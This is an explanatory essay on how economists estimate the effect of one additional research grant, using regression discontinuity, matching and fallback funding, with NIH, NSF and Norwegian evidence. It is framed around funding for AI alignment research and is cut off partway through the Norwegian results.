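# Who gains most from an additional research grant, and what that implies for AI alignment funding

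## How the effect of one more grant is measured

*Scientific Grant Funding* (Azoulay and Li, 2022) defines a research grant roughly as money that a funder pays in advance for work whose result neither side can specify. Most competitive public money for science reaches researchers through grants. Researchers write proposals, other researchers score them, and the funder pays for the best-scored ones until its budget runs out. Since at least the 1980s, economists and sociologists of science have tried to estimate how much grants change what researchers produce.

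A funder with a little more to spend needs to know the effect of the marginal grant, the one that would go to the applicant or programme next in line. This effect can differ from that of the average grant. The funder also needs to know the grant's additionality, meaning the part of the funded work that nobody would have done without it. Funders of AI alignment research (research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend) face both questions whenever they open a call to professors who already have salaries, laboratories and other grants.

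### Why winners publish more anyway

Azoulay and Li imagine a scientist who, two years after an award, has trained three graduate students and published ten articles. Measuring the grant's effect requires knowing what she would have published without it, which nobody can observe. Comparing winners with unsuccessful applicants is misleading because reviewers try to pick productive people and partly succeed.

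An invented example shows how large the error can be. Of 100 applicants, 50 are prolific and will write 12 papers each over the next five years, while the other 50 will write 6 each. The grant has no effect on how many papers anyone writes. Reviewers fund 40 of the prolific applicants and 10 of the others. Winners then average 10.8 papers and losers 7.2, so a naive comparison of the two groups overstates the grant's effect by 3.6 papers per winner.

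Real applicants differ in the same direction. *The Impact of Research Grants on Publications and Patents Across Disciplines* (Adda, Oliboni and Ottaviani, 2023) found that successful applicants to Norway's national research council had about 101 earlier publications on average, against 88 for unsuccessful ones. In the second to fourth years after applying, the successful applicants published about 3.0 more articles than the unsuccessful ones. Adjusting for reviewers' grades, earlier output, field, year and a few personal characteristics reduced this gap to 1.5.

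A lottery would remove the problem, because winning would not depend on how prolific an applicant is. Azoulay and Li suggest a version that funders might tolerate, where the funder screens out weak proposals and then draws the winners at random from the rest. Funders have been reluctant to do this, so most of the evidence comes from the funding cutoffs they already use.

### Comparing applicants on either side of the line

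Regression discontinuity compares applicants who scored just above a cutoff with near misses, who scored just below it. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2021) traces the method to a 1960 paper by Thistlethwaite and Campbell. The method needs a score, a cutoff, and a rule that gives the grant to everyone above the cutoff and no one below it.

The analyst first subtracts the cutoff from every score, so that zero marks the line; this allows many competitions with different cutoffs to go into one dataset. The next step is to keep the applications within some distance of zero and fit a line, or a gentle curve, relating score to later output on each side separately. Output here means papers, though it could be citations or patents. Extending both lines to zero leaves a vertical gap between them, and that gap is the estimate:

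effect at the cutoff = expected output just above − expected output just below

The comparison is valid only if, without the grant, average output would have risen smoothly with the score, with no jump at the cutoff. That condition would fail if applicants could push their own scores past the cutoff. Jacob and Lefgren (2007), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, thought this unlikely at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, because nobody there knows the cutoff until reviewers have scored all the applications. Analysts can also run the same comparison on papers that applicants published before they applied. The grant cannot have affected those papers, so a jump at the cutoff suggests that the two groups differ in some other way.

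Funders seldom follow their own rankings to the letter. Officials reach down the list for a proposal that suits the agency's mission, winners turn awards down, and losers revise their proposals and win the next round. Crossing the cutoff then changes only the chance of funding, and the design becomes "fuzzy". Suppose that 20 percent of applicants just below the line end up with a grant and 70 percent of those just above it. The first group averages 10.0 papers over five years and the second 10.5. Crossing the line has raised the chance of funding by 50 points and output by half a paper. Only the half of applicants whose funding hinged on the line can have produced that difference, so the grant must have added a whole paper for each of them:

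0.5 papers ÷ 0.5 = 1 paper per grant

Dividing by the jump in the chance of funding is valid only if crossing the cutoff affects outcomes solely through the grant. If a high score impressed a hiring committee even without an award, the calculation would wrongly count that benefit as an effect of the grant. The division also magnifies noise. In the Norwegian data, crossing the cutoff raised the chance of funding by about 22 points, so the division multiplies any chance difference in outcomes between the two sides by about four and a half. For the number of articles, the standard error (the usual measure of an estimate's imprecision) was about 0.4 in an ordinary regression and 2.0 in the fuzzy design with the same adjustments.

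A fuzzy estimate also covers only the people whose eventual funding depended on the cutoff. Jacob and Lefgren point out that an applicant who narrowly misses the cutoff but later resubmits and wins drops out of the comparison, because the first rejection didn't change whether that person eventually got a grant. The remaining near misses either failed again or never reapplied, and some of those who never reapplied probably had other funding. Jacob and Lefgren expected this to make their estimate for research grants somewhat lower than the true effect for everyone near the cutoff.

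In *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, Ginther and Heggeness (2020) concluded that regression discontinuity was invalid for NIH postdoctoral fellowships from 1996 to 2008. Only 10.7 percent of applicants were in funding rounds that strictly followed the scores, and only 47.9 percent were in rounds where fewer than a tenth of cases were exceptions. An institute with a strong batch of applicants could also raise the number of awards, so the funding cutoff depended on who had applied.

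Jacob and Lefgren had used a fuzzy design on the same fellowship scheme, mostly in earlier years. They argued that officials' private judgements in making out-of-order awards do not bias the design, because it uses only the part of funding that the score predicts. This argument works when the exceptions are scattered around a real funding line, but it helps little in rounds where no line exists or where the line moved with the quality of the applicants. The objection is weaker for large project grants, where Ginther and Heggeness themselves regard discretion as minimal.

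### Matching and weighting

When there is no usable cutoff, analysts instead match each winner with a losing applicant of similar age, field, training and publication record, then compare what the two went on to do. Exact matches become rare when there are many characteristics, so analysts often combine them into a propensity score, the estimated chance that an applicant with those characteristics wins. They can then match applicants on that score or use it to weight the data.

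In the earlier example of 100 applicants, prolific applicants won 80 percent of the time and the others 20 percent. Each winner's weight is 1 divided by their chance of winning, which is 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 for a prolific winner and 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 for any other winner. The 40 prolific winners then have a total weight of 50, as do the 10 other winners, and the weighted average for all winners is 9 papers. Each loser's weight is 1 divided by their chance of losing, and the losers' weighted average is also 9 papers, so the false gain of 3.6 papers disappears.

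Weighting removes the 3.6-paper difference because the data recorded which applicants were prolific. Suppose instead that the 50 stronger applicants had the same publication records as everyone else and differed only in the quality of their ideas, which reviewers could see in the proposals but the dataset left out. Every applicant would then appear to have a 50 percent chance of winning, all the weights would be equal, and the difference would remain. Matching and weighting both assume that, among applicants with the same recorded characteristics, winning is unrelated to how productive they would otherwise have been. Regression discontinuity does not need this assumption, since whatever reviewers saw in the proposals should be much the same just above the funding line as just below it.

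Ginther and Heggeness instead used matching, which assumes that funded and unfunded applicants with similar records have no important hidden differences. They defended this assumption for their fellowships by arguing that the awarding institute had no information that was missing from their data. This seems doubtful, because they also report that programme staff assessed the full application, including the reviewers' written summary, which would have given staff much more information than a table of ages, degrees and scores. Analysts can test the method on an outcome from before the award, but this only detects hidden differences that had already affected recorded outcomes.

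### Applicants far from the line

Okamoto (2025), in *Joint Inference for the Regression Discontinuity Effect and Its External Validity*, notes that the standard regression discontinuity design gives no information about effects away from the cutoff. A keyword search of 70 applied studies published in leading economics journals between 2020 and 2024 found only 26 that touched on the issue.

Okamoto proposes reporting the slope of the effect at the cutoff as well as its size. Suppose grants in two programmes each add one paper at the cutoff, but the slope is zero in programme A, while in programme B the effect shrinks by 0.1 papers for each point an applicant scores above the cutoff. If the effect keeps changing at the same rate, a grant to someone ten points above the cutoff adds one paper in A and none in B. Top-ranked winners could gain less than people at the cutoff because other funders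 want them too, or more because their ideas are better, and an estimate at the cutoff cannot show which.

This narrowness is mostly an advantage for measuring the effect of one more grant. A funder that adds 5 percent to its budget will pay for proposals just below the current cutoff, and the method studies applicants near that cutoff. The estimate is a weak guide to larger changes, because a funder that doubles its budget will reach much further down the list, and one that closes a programme will also take money from the top-ranked applicants.

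### Winning the award and having the money

Researchers who lose a competition usually still have some funding. Money they obtain from other sources after a refusal is called fallback funding, and it can come from another agency, a foundation, their own university or a co-author who holds a grant. *Early-career setback and future career impact* reports that near misses at the NIH received on average $0.29 million less NIH money per person than narrow winners in the first five years, but that this shortfall disappeared in the next five.

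All the methods above therefore compare winning an award with the next best option. Suppose that a grant's worth of money always lets a researcher write 4 extra papers. If three quarters of near misses find the same sum elsewhere, they average 3 of those 4 papers, and winning the award adds only 1. If only a quarter find it, winning adds 3. The money is equally productive in both cases, and the measured effect of the award differs threefold. In the simple case where fallback funding either replaces the whole grant or fails entirely:

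effect of winning = effect of having the money × share of losers who find no replacement

Adda and colleagues therefore treat such estimates as lower bounds on the effect of funding. An estimate of one additional paper could mean that the grant was productive but most unsuccessful applicants found other funding, or that the grant was unproductive and none of them did. Jacob and Lefgren could not tell which explanation was right from their small estimates for NIH grants alone, so they looked for signs of replacement funding in the unsuccessful applicants' later papers.

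They also worked out when replacement should be complete. If there are many funders, all of them know how able each researcher is, and all want to put money where it will produce the most, then a researcher whom one funder turns down will get compensating funds from another. Replacement is partial when funders have different goals or information, for instance when one agency cares about a subfield that the rest ignore. So a funder with unusual priorities should expect more additionality than one that backs the same researchers as everyone else.

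### Three ways to gain more

The claim that early-career researchers "gain more" from a grant than established ones can refer to extra papers, a percentage rise in papers, or extra papers per unit of money. Who gains more can depend on which measure is used, as an example with two invented researchers shows.

| | Established researcher | Early-career researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in five years without the grant | 20 | 4 |
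| Papers in five years with the grant | 22 | 5 |
| Cost of the grant | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Extra papers | 2 | 1 |
| Percentage rise | 10% | 25% |
| Extra papers per $1 million | 2 | 10 |

The established researcher gains more papers, but the early-career researcher gains more in percentage terms and per dollar. If the early-career grant cost $600,000, it would yield about 1.7 papers per million dollars, which is fewer than the established researcher's grant yields.

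Published results mix these measures. Jacob and Lefgren estimated a gain of about one paper, which was a 20 percent rise for NIH postdoctoral fellows and a 7 percent rise for holders of the agency's much larger research grants. *The Impact Of NSF Support For Basic Research In Economics* gives the gain from an additional $10,000. Others report an elasticity, the percentage change in output that goes with 1 percent more money. Mairesse, Pezzoni and colleagues (2018), in *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science*, put it at 0.43 for the papers they could tie to a given grant. Researchers with the same elasticity can gain different numbers of papers per dollar. With an elasticity of 0.5, a researcher with $2 million and 20 papers gains 0.1 papers from an extra $20,000, or 5 per million dollars. One with $100,000 and 4 papers gains 0.02 papers from an extra $1,000, or 20 per million dollars.

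A funder with a fixed budget should care most about the return per unit of money. Percentage gains exaggerate the benefit to researchers who start from a low base, and counts of extra papers favour those who receive larger grants.

### What a paper count leaves out

These measures treat papers as interchangeable, which they are not. *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output* reports that laboratories with more money publish more papers, but the average citation impact of those papers stays about the same. At a small, highly selective US university, Mairesse and colleagues found that researchers with more separate grants but the same total funding wrote more articles in journals of lower average impact, a trade-off that a paper count would record as a pure gain.

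Paper counts also suit cautious research better than risky research. Azoulay and Li write that investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a US charity that tolerates early failure, produced very highly cited papers at a higher rate than similar NIH grantees, and also more papers that hardly anyone cited. A simple total would miss this difference. It is also hard to tell which papers belong to which grant, since a researcher may hold several at once. Mairesse and colleagues credited a paper to a grant only when a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher on that grant's payroll had co-written it. Counting everything a person publishes, as Jacob and Lefgren did, avoids guessing which grant a paper belongs to, but makes one grant's effect harder to see in the much larger total.

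The measured effect can also depend on the period in which output is counted. Adda and colleagues counted output in the second to fourth years after application, and warned that the smaller effect they found for less experienced researchers might reflect a temporary dip while people train.

### Whose research increases

A funder may want a grant to change what a researcher works on as well as how much she publishes. Suppose a researcher would have written 10 papers without a grant, 1 of them on the funder's subject, and writes 11 with it, 4 of them on the subject. Her total output has risen by 1 paper and her output on the subject by 3. The other 2 papers come from redirection, a change in what she works on. Redirection is a real gain for a funder that cares about the subject, but a study of total output does not measure it, so an alignment grant's effect has to be split into quantity and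 redirection. Relabelling can produce the same figures. If the 3 additional papers on the subject are ones she would have written anyway, with new introductions in the language of the funder's call, the grant has added no work on the subject.

Jacob and Lefgren made an early attempt to measure the direction of research by checking how much applicants published in the journals most popular among the awarding institute's grantees. This detects moves between fields but would miss most changes of topic within a field.

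The effect on research as a whole can be larger or smaller than the effect on the grantee. Azoulay and Li give the case of two applicants with similar ideas. A grant that lets one publish first transforms her record but does little for the field, which would have had the result anyway. Fallback funding can make the total effect larger than the effect on the grantee. In the earlier example, winning added only 1 paper because three quarters of the losers would have found the money elsewhere. When an applicant who would have done so wins, the other funder can give its money to someone else. If that person uses it equally well, the award adds on average 3 papers elsewhere, for a total gain of 4. Jacob and Lefgren similarly note that NIH money may increase the total amount of research without changing what the marginal applicant does. A funder interested in only one subject gains less from this,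 because a general science agency will probably spend the money it saved on something else.

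## Grants from two US agencies: the NIH and the NSF

Jacob and Lefgren studied two NIH schemes for researchers at different stages of their careers. The F32 fellowship pays the salary of a postdoctoral researcher, someone who has recently finished a doctorate and works in a senior scientist's laboratory. The R01, the agency's standard research grant, pays for a project's staff, equipment and other costs. Jacob and Lefgren estimated that winning either leads to about one more publication over the following five years.

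The fellowship applicants were 32 years old on average and had published about 3.5 papers in the previous five years. Fewer than 2 percent had held NIH funding in that time. R01 applicants were 46 on average and had published about 16 papers, and 78 percent had held NIH funding. This comparison treats the fellowship applicants as early-career researchers and the R01 applicants as established ones, although some R01 applicants were setting up their first laboratory.

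### How they drew the funding line

The NIH's records cover successful and unsuccessful applications from 1980 to 2000. Jacob and Lefgren left out proposals that answered a targeted call, so their results describe research on topics the applicants chose themselves. They also left out the R01 proposals that reviewers had not scored, which were generally the weakest.

The records do not list applicants' papers, so Jacob and Lefgren searched a publication database by surname and first initial. This method works badly for common names (1,662 people called Smith applied to the NIH in the period), so they kept only applicants whose surname belonged to ten or fewer NIH applicants. After some smaller exclusions, they were left with 13,462 fellowship applications and 54,742 R01 applications.

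The NIH has separate institutes for cancer, ageing and so on, each with its own budget, so the study had dozens of cutoffs. Officials sometimes departed from the ranking, so Jacob and Lefgren worked out where each cutoff would have fallen if officials had followed it. If an institute made 50 awards in a year, the cutoff was the 50th-best score, even if officials had skipped a few of the top 50 and funded applications ranked as low as 60th.

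This line does not fully determine who wins. Among fellowship applicants who scored well enough, 26 percent did not receive the award, some because they took another job. Overall, crossing the line raised the chance of a fellowship by 34 percentage points.

The line mattered less for R01s because losers often revised their proposals and won later. About 96 percent of applicants on the right side of the line eventually got the grant, as did 48 percent of those who missed it, according to the study's results table. (The study's text gives 24 percent, which does not fit with the 72 percent of all R01 applications in the sample that eventually succeeded.) Crossing the line raised the chance of ever winning by only 16 percentage points.

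Jacob and Lefgren also used the R01 data to test whether the slope of output against score changed at the funding cutoff. Nearly everyone above the cutoff eventually won a grant, so a better score there made little difference to the chance of funding. Below it, the chance of winning on a later attempt fell steadily as scores worsened. If grants raise output, then output should fall faster with worsening scores below the cutoff than above it. This method uses data further from the cutoff, and it depends heavily on assuming the right curve for how output would vary with scores without the grants. When Jacob and Lefgren assumed a straight line instead of a curve, the estimated effect of an R01 changed from 0.85 extra papers to a loss of 0.26, and the grant appeared to reduce its winner's citations by 161.

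Jacob and Lefgren also dropped 5,089 R01 applications from institutes and years in which more than a tenth of decisions went against the scores. They describe no such exclusion for fellowships, although officials used more discretion there. Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, found that about one in eight fellowship decisions from 1996 to 2008 went against the scores. Institutes also awarded fellowships in several rounds a year, but Jacob and Lefgren used a single cutoff for each institute and year, so some people they counted as missing the cutoff had met the one for their own round. The fellowship results therefore deserve less confidence than their small standard errors suggest.

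### One more paper from each

Jacob and Lefgren estimated each effect with the fuzzy regression discontinuity design and with an ordinary regression. The ordinary regression compares all winners and losers after adjusting for review score, background, earlier papers and earlier funding. Output means papers in the five years after the application. Brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals.

| | Postdoctoral fellowship (F32) | Research grant (R01) |
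|---|---|---|
| Average papers in the comparison group | 4.6 | 14.5 |
| Extra papers, regression discontinuity | 0.86 (0.06 to 1.66) | 0.85 (−1.07 to 2.77) |
| Extra papers, ordinary regression | 0.65 (0.45 to 0.85) | 1.18 (0.91 to 1.45) |
| Percentage rise, by the two methods | 19% and 14% | 6% and 8% |

Jacob and Lefgren summarise these results as rises of about 20 percent for fellows and 7 percent for R01 holders. *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) gives the same figure for fellowships.

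The regression discontinuity estimate for R01s is compatible with anything from a loss of one paper to a gain of almost three. The claim that an R01 adds about one paper therefore depends mainly on the ordinary regression, which cannot adjust for unrecorded differences between winners and losers. Before any adjustment, R01 winners published 2.6 more papers than losers, and adjusting for recorded differences removed more than half of that gap. Better records might well have removed more, so Jacob and Lefgren treat the regression's estimate of 1.18 papers as an upper bound.

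They treat 0.85 as a lower bound because the R01 winners in this comparison were probably somewhat weaker researchers to begin with. The same design, applied to papers from the ten years before the application, implied that winners had published 5.5 fewer than comparable losers. The effect is less certain than the bounds of 0.85 and 1.18 papers suggest, because the lower figure has a standard error of almost one paper.

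The same check went better for fellowships. Winners had still published about half a paper more than comparable losers before they applied, but the difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Adjusting for earlier output and background lowered the estimated effect of a fellowship from 1.26 papers to 0.86.

Neither award had a clear effect on citations in the regression discontinuity estimates. The estimated gains were about 23 citations on a base of 200 for fellows and about 38 on a base of 485 for R01 winners, both smaller than their standard errors. There was weak evidence that R01 winners published more papers as first author, about 0.6 more on a base of 2.7.

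The fellowship's effect on papers may last. Six to ten years after applying, fellows published an estimated 1.2 more papers than they otherwise would have, on a base of 5.8, though this result was significant only at the 10 percent level. Jacob and Lefgren think part of the effect comes from people who would otherwise have left research. After adjusting for recorded differences between applicants, they estimate that a fellowship raised the chance of publishing anything in the first five years by 8 percentage points. When they also allow for hidden differences, the estimate falls to 3 points, with a wide margin of error.

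Results for later funding depend on the method in the same way. Heggeness and colleagues matched fellows with similar losing applicants and found that a fellowship raised the chance of later winning an NIH research grant by 4.0 to 6.3 percentage points, and of winning an R01 or its equivalent by 2.6 to 4.6 points. In Jacob and Lefgren's simpler model, the chance of NIH funding six to ten years later also rose by 4 points, but in the version that allows for hidden differences between applicants, the rise was close to zero. The second estimate is imprecise enough that the matching results could still be right.

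### The same gain at a different price

The gains of 0.86 and 0.85 papers are practically equal, and the fellows' percentage rise is larger only because they publish fewer papers to start with. So this study doesn't support the idea that early-career researchers gain more papers from a grant than established ones do. It could support shifting money towards them only because fellowships are cheap.

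An average R01 was worth roughly $1.7 million. Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, put the cost of an F32 at about $60,000 in 2016, or $120,000 over a typical two years. At these prices the regression discontinuity estimates imply:

fellowship: 0.86 papers ÷ $0.12 million ≈ 7 papers per million dollars

R01: 0.85 papers ÷ $1.7 million = 0.5 papers per million dollars

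F32 fellowships can pay a salary for up to three years, according to UVA School of Medicine's *Analysis Reveals Return on Investment From NIH Funding* (2025). Three years at $60,000 a year would lower the fellowship's figure to about 5 papers per million dollars. The prices come from different periods, which probably makes the fellowship look less productive per dollar than it was, because it cost less in 2008 (about $49,000) and presumably even less in the 1980s and 1990s.

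The statistical uncertainty matters more, because at the bottom of the confidence interval a two-year fellowship adds only 0.06 papers, or about 0.5 per million dollars, which is no better than the R01. The ordinary regressions show a much clearer difference, with about 5.4 papers per million dollars for fellowships and 0.7 for R01s, but hidden differences between winners and losers are more likely to bias them. A large advantage for fellowships seems likely to me, but a factor of fourteen is far too exact.

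The comparison also holds only for modest shifts of money. A fellowship pays one person's salary, and that person works in a laboratory that other grants support. A funder that moved all its money from R01s to fellowships would leave its fellows without laboratories to work in.

Counting the papers that acknowledge a grant suggests a much larger effect. *Publication rates from biomedical and behavioral and social science R01s* reports an average of 17 publications linked to each R01 or similar grant that the NIH awarded from 2008 to 2014. Jacob and Lefgren studied different years and counted papers differently, but if an R01 really adds about one paper, its holder would have published nearly as many papers without it, though not necessarily the same ones.

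Jacob and Lefgren also used ordinary regressions to compare younger and older applicants within each scheme. An R01 added 78 citations for researchers under 45 and 15 for older ones, a statistically significant difference. When each paper was divided by its number of authors, an R01 added 0.39 papers for the younger group and 0.30 for the older group, which is no clear difference. By the same measure, a fellowship added 0.06 papers for applicants under 30 and 0.16 for the rest, again no clear difference. Jacob and Lefgren tested many subgroups and advise caution about all of these results.

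### Where refused applicants find money

Jacob and Lefgren attribute the small effect of R01s to competition among funders. Each extra dollar adds less to a project than the one before, so a funder that wants to use its money well will prefer a good researcher who has just been turned down for a grant to an equally good one who has just won one. The rejected researcher may get money from a foundation, a university or the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research outside medicine. They may also work with a colleague who already has a grant.

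Jacob and Lefgren's data on NSF grants show a little of this. Winning an R01 reduced a researcher's NSF funding by about $22,000 over five years, just over 1 percent of the value of an average R01. They call this a lower bound, since the NSF is only one of many possible other sources of funding.

Jacob and Lefgren also sampled 500 researchers from the three largest institutes and looked for two papers by each, published three to five years after the application. They found 84 percent of the papers and recorded every funder named in the acknowledgements. Winners' papers were 18 percentage points more likely than losers' papers to credit the NIH. But 82 percent of the losers' papers credited at least one funder, and the winners' figure was only about one percentage point higher. The number of funders did not differ clearly either. Jacob and Lefgren conclude that co-authors, smaller funders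 and universities protect researchers from losing funding for their best projects.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. If unsuccessful applicants had replaced the grant with money from outside the NIH, their papers should have credited outside funders more often. The difference was only 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 5. But 57 percent of their papers credited the NIH, so much of the replacement funding probably came from the applicants' other NIH grants or their co-authors' NIH grants.

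The sample also contains only published papers, so it misses projects that stopped before publication for lack of money. Jacob and Lefgren think that losing a grant probably stops some marginal projects. Acknowledgements don't show grant amounts, so a small university award counts as much as a full R01.

Jacob and Lefgren acknowledge another possible explanation for a near-zero effect, which is that extra money may add little to the output of researchers who already have plenty. Most R01 applicants had recent NIH funding, and a laboratory head has limited time to supervise more people. The idea that losers fully replaced the lost money also fits awkwardly with the finding that R01 winners received about $649,000 more from the NIH than losers in years six to ten, though some of that was probably renewal of the original grant. *Early-career setback and future career impact* reports that NIH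 near misses and narrow winners published similar numbers of papers over ten years. Either explanation could account for that result. Norway offers a better test because researchers there have fewer other funders.

Rejected fellowship applicants also have other sources of funding. Heggeness and colleagues say their usual options include a job on a mentor's research grant, a place on a training programme, a foundation award, a second application, or leaving academic research. When the NIH's budget doubled between 1998 and 2003, new fellowship applications fell from about 2,100 in 1998 to about 1,500 in 2002. Heggeness and colleagues suggest that larger research budgets had created more postdoctoral jobs, so fewer people needed a fellowship. The fellowship's extra paper is therefore a gain over a mixture of these alternatives, many of which the NIH also funds.

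### What happens to the money a winner releases

If the competing-funders explanation is right, an R01 also frees money for other researchers, and not only at other agencies. A winner who would otherwise have relied on a co-author's grant leaves the co-author more to spend. An applicant who wins on the first attempt does not use up funding in the next round.

In the earlier example, a grant's worth of money produced 4 papers, 1 from the winner and 3 from whoever received the released money. Those recipients may have had fallback funding as well, in which case some of the money moves on again. Suppose that every recipient would have replaced three quarters of it from elsewhere. The first winner gains 1 paper and releases three quarters of a grant. The next recipients gain 0.75 papers between them and release three quarters of what they received, and so on:

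1 + 0.75 + 0.56 + 0.42 + … = 4 papers

Each recipient of a full grant gains at most one paper, but the system gains all four. The money keeps passing between researchers until it reaches people who had no alternative funding, and they produce the extra research.

This calculation holds only if every funder along the way keeps its research budget fixed and spends the freed money equally well. A university that no longer has to support a professor who was refused a grant might spend the savings on teaching. And if R01s have small effects because well-funded laboratories cannot use more money productively, there is little or no money to free, and the system gains no more than the winner does. Both explanations fit the estimate of about one paper, but they imply different answers about whether a larger NIH budget would produce much more research, and comparing individual winners and losers cannot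 show which is right.

Paper counts can also mislead at this scale because journals publish a limited number of articles, and one researcher's extra paper may take another's place. Arora and Gambardella make this point in *The Impact Of NSF Support For Basic Research In Economics*, and concluded that their data could show how a grant changes an individual's output but not how it changes the output of economics as a whole.

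### Economists at the NSF

Arora and Gambardella studied 1,473 applications to the NSF's economics programme from 1985 to 1990, of which the agency funded 414. They measured output over five years by weighting each article by how often other economists cited its journal, dividing by the number of authors, and adding up the results. On this scale a single-authored article in the *American Economic Review* counted for about 34 units, one in the *Journal of Economic Theory* for about 22, and one in any journal outside the top 50 for 1.

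They grouped applicants by years since their doctorate: less than five ("junior", whatever the person's job title), 6 to 10, 11 to 15, and 16 or more.

Winners produced about 109 units in the five years before applying and about 101 in the five years after, while losers produced about 51 in each period. The gap therefore existed before the awards and narrowed slightly after them. The grants may still have helped, because people who apply after an unusually good spell tend to fall back towards their average, and Arora and Gambardella found strong signs of this. The estimated effect of a grant depends heavily on how one adjusts for past output.

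They first adjusted the comparison by grouping male applicants by career stage, review score, type of institution and past output, then comparing the change in output for winners and losers within each group. Winners did better in 20 of the 32 groups. If the grants had no effect and each group were a coin toss, winners would do better in at least 20 groups about one time in nine. The difference was statistically significant, at the lenient 10 percent level, in four of the 20 groups, and only one of those four groups consisted of junior researchers.

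The larger effect for junior economists comes from a regression on all 1,473 applications. It adjusts for past output, type of institution and a few other characteristics, and estimates a separate effect for each career stage.

| Years since doctorate | Rise in output with a grant | Units lost if a typical winner had been refused |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 60% | 46 |
| 6 to 10 | 40% | 31 |
| 11 to 15 | 28% | 19 |
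| 16 or more | 6% | 5.5 |

The gain of 46 units for a junior economist is equivalent to about two single-authored articles in the *Journal of Economic Theory*, while the most senior group's gain of 5.5 units is equivalent to about one in the *Southern Economic Journal*. Unlike in the NIH results, junior researchers gained more in absolute terms as well as in percentages, and they did so with smaller grants, which averaged about $69,000 for juniors and $98,000 for the most senior group. The difference in gains between those two groups is about twice its standard error, but the differences between neighbouring groups are too small to be statistically distinguishable.

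Arora and Gambardella also asked whether winners with larger grants published more. Among junior researchers, 1 percent more money was associated with 0.73 percent more output, or about 13 more units of output for an extra $10,000. The relationship was practically zero in the two middle groups, and in the most senior group an extra $10,000 was associated with about 2 more units. In the abstract of the version published in 2005, they describe the NSF's effect as modest, except for more junior scholars.

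### Whether selection could produce the pattern

Selection alone could produce a result like this. In a hypothetical pool of 100 junior economists, 25 will produce 24 units of output each and 75 will produce 8 each, with or without a grant. Their publication records are too short to tell the two groups apart, but reviewers can partly do so from the proposals. The NSF makes 28 awards, 15 to the stronger group and 13 to the weaker one. Winners then average 16.6 units and losers 10.2. The grants have no effect, but they appear to raise output by 62 percent, about as much as Arora and Gambardella found for juniors. Among senior economists with the same mix of abilities, publication records would be long enough to tell the groups apart, and adjusting for past output would remove the false effect.

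The data fit this explanation in several ways. Among junior economists, 1 percent more past output went with 0.32 percent more later output, about half the 0.64 to 0.72 percent found in the other groups. Past output also barely predicted whether a junior applicant won once Arora and Gambardella adjusted for the review score, so the NSF was evidently choosing among juniors on other grounds. And the regression behind the 60 percent figure does not adjust for the review score, so whatever reviewers saw in a proposal could be counted as an effect of the grant.

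The result for grant size has a similar weakness. Among junior winners, the amount requested predicted output at least as well as the amount received. Requesting money does not itself fund research, so this may mean that more able or ambitious young economists asked for more. It could also mean little, because juniors' awards followed their requests closely and the data can hardly separate the two.

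Arora and Gambardella acknowledge the problem. They suggest that perhaps only the strongest researchers apply early in their careers, and that weaker records at that stage might explain part of the larger effect for juniors.

A comparison in the study's appendix gives the junior effect only slight support. It compares winners and losers among men with similar review scores, including a middling band in which the NSF had considerable discretion. In that band, output rose by about 65 units among junior winners and by a little over 30 among junior losers. Among the most senior applicants, winners' output rose by 12 units more than losers' if they had strong earlier records, and by 14 units less if they had weaker ones. None of these differences is statistically significant. Comparing men with similar scores removes much of the selection in the invented example, but not the influence of whatever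 else NSF officials considered when they chose among those proposals. This is the closest the study comes to comparing near misses with narrow winners, but it covers only about 40 junior applications, and the advantage of winning largely disappears among juniors with better scores.

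## Grants where other money is scarce: Norway and the former Soviet Union

Jacob and Lefgren suggested that an R01 grant adds little to the winner's output because rejected applicants find money elsewhere. If they were right, a grant should matter more where applicants have few other funders. Norwegian researchers depend heavily on one national research council, and scientists in the former Soviet Union had almost no funders in the early 1990s.

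### How the Norwegian study drew its line

Adda and colleagues studied applications to the Research Council of Norway from 2011 to 2018. The council supports every discipline and had a budget of 11.9 billion kroner in 2021. Of the 6,665 researchers in the data, 3,051 won at least one grant. Norway keeps a national register of publications with a unique identifier for each researcher, so Adda and colleagues did not have to match papers by surname as Jacob and Lefgren did.

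Panels of four to seven reviewers, most of them from outside Norway, grade each proposal, with 7 as the top grade. The reviewers first grade individually, then meet and agree on a whole number. Separate boards choose the winners, mostly following the panels' ranking but also considering how well each proposal fits the programme's priorities. The council favours women when grades are equal.

Adda and colleagues used the average of the members' separate grades, which distinguishes applicants more finely than the agreed grade does. They lacked full records of which panel had handled which application, so they estimated a cutoff for each programme in each year, set at the grade that about 85 percent of the funded applications reached. They assumed that the board picked the winners below the cutoff for special reasons. In a programme with 20 awards, these would be the three winners with the lowest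 grades.

The resulting cutoff is approximate, and the comparison includes applicants up to 1.5 grade points on either side of it. That range keeps 10,274 observations, compared with 11,573 in the ordinary regression on applicants with any grade. Many of these applicants were neither near misses nor narrow winners, so the result depends on how well straight lines describe the relationship between grades and later output.

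### Five extra articles or one

Unsuccessful applicants published an average of 9.07 articles in the second to fourth years after applying. Adda and colleagues' preferred estimate is that a grant adds 5.14 articles, or 57 percent (95 percent confidence interval 1.2 to 9.1 articles). This estimate adjusts for grades, gender, field, years since first publication, and earlier publications and patents. When they also adjust for the year of application, the estimate falls to 1.23 articles, or 14 percent, and is no longer statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval −2.5 to 5.0 articles).

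A sound regression discontinuity estimate should change little with this adjustment, because each cutoff belongs to a single programme and year, and applicants just above and just below it applied at the same time. But with such a wide band, the mix of years can differ between the two sides.

Suppose that every applicant in one year publishes 12 articles and every applicant in another year publishes 6, with or without a grant. In the first year 60 of 100 applicants land above the line, and in the second year 40 of 100 do. Applicants above the line then average 9.6 articles and those below it 8.4, although the grants did nothing. Crossing the line raises the chance of funding by about 22 points, so the fuzzy design magnifies the false gap:

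1.2 articles ÷ 0.22 ≈ 5.5 articles per grant

Fitting lines through the grades might remove part of this error, and comparing people who applied in the same year removes all of it. This is only one possible reason the estimate falls so far, and Adda and colleagues do not explain the drop. But recorded output may well have differed by year, because the counting window for people who applied in 2018 runs to 2022, and some of their articles may have reached the register too late for the study.

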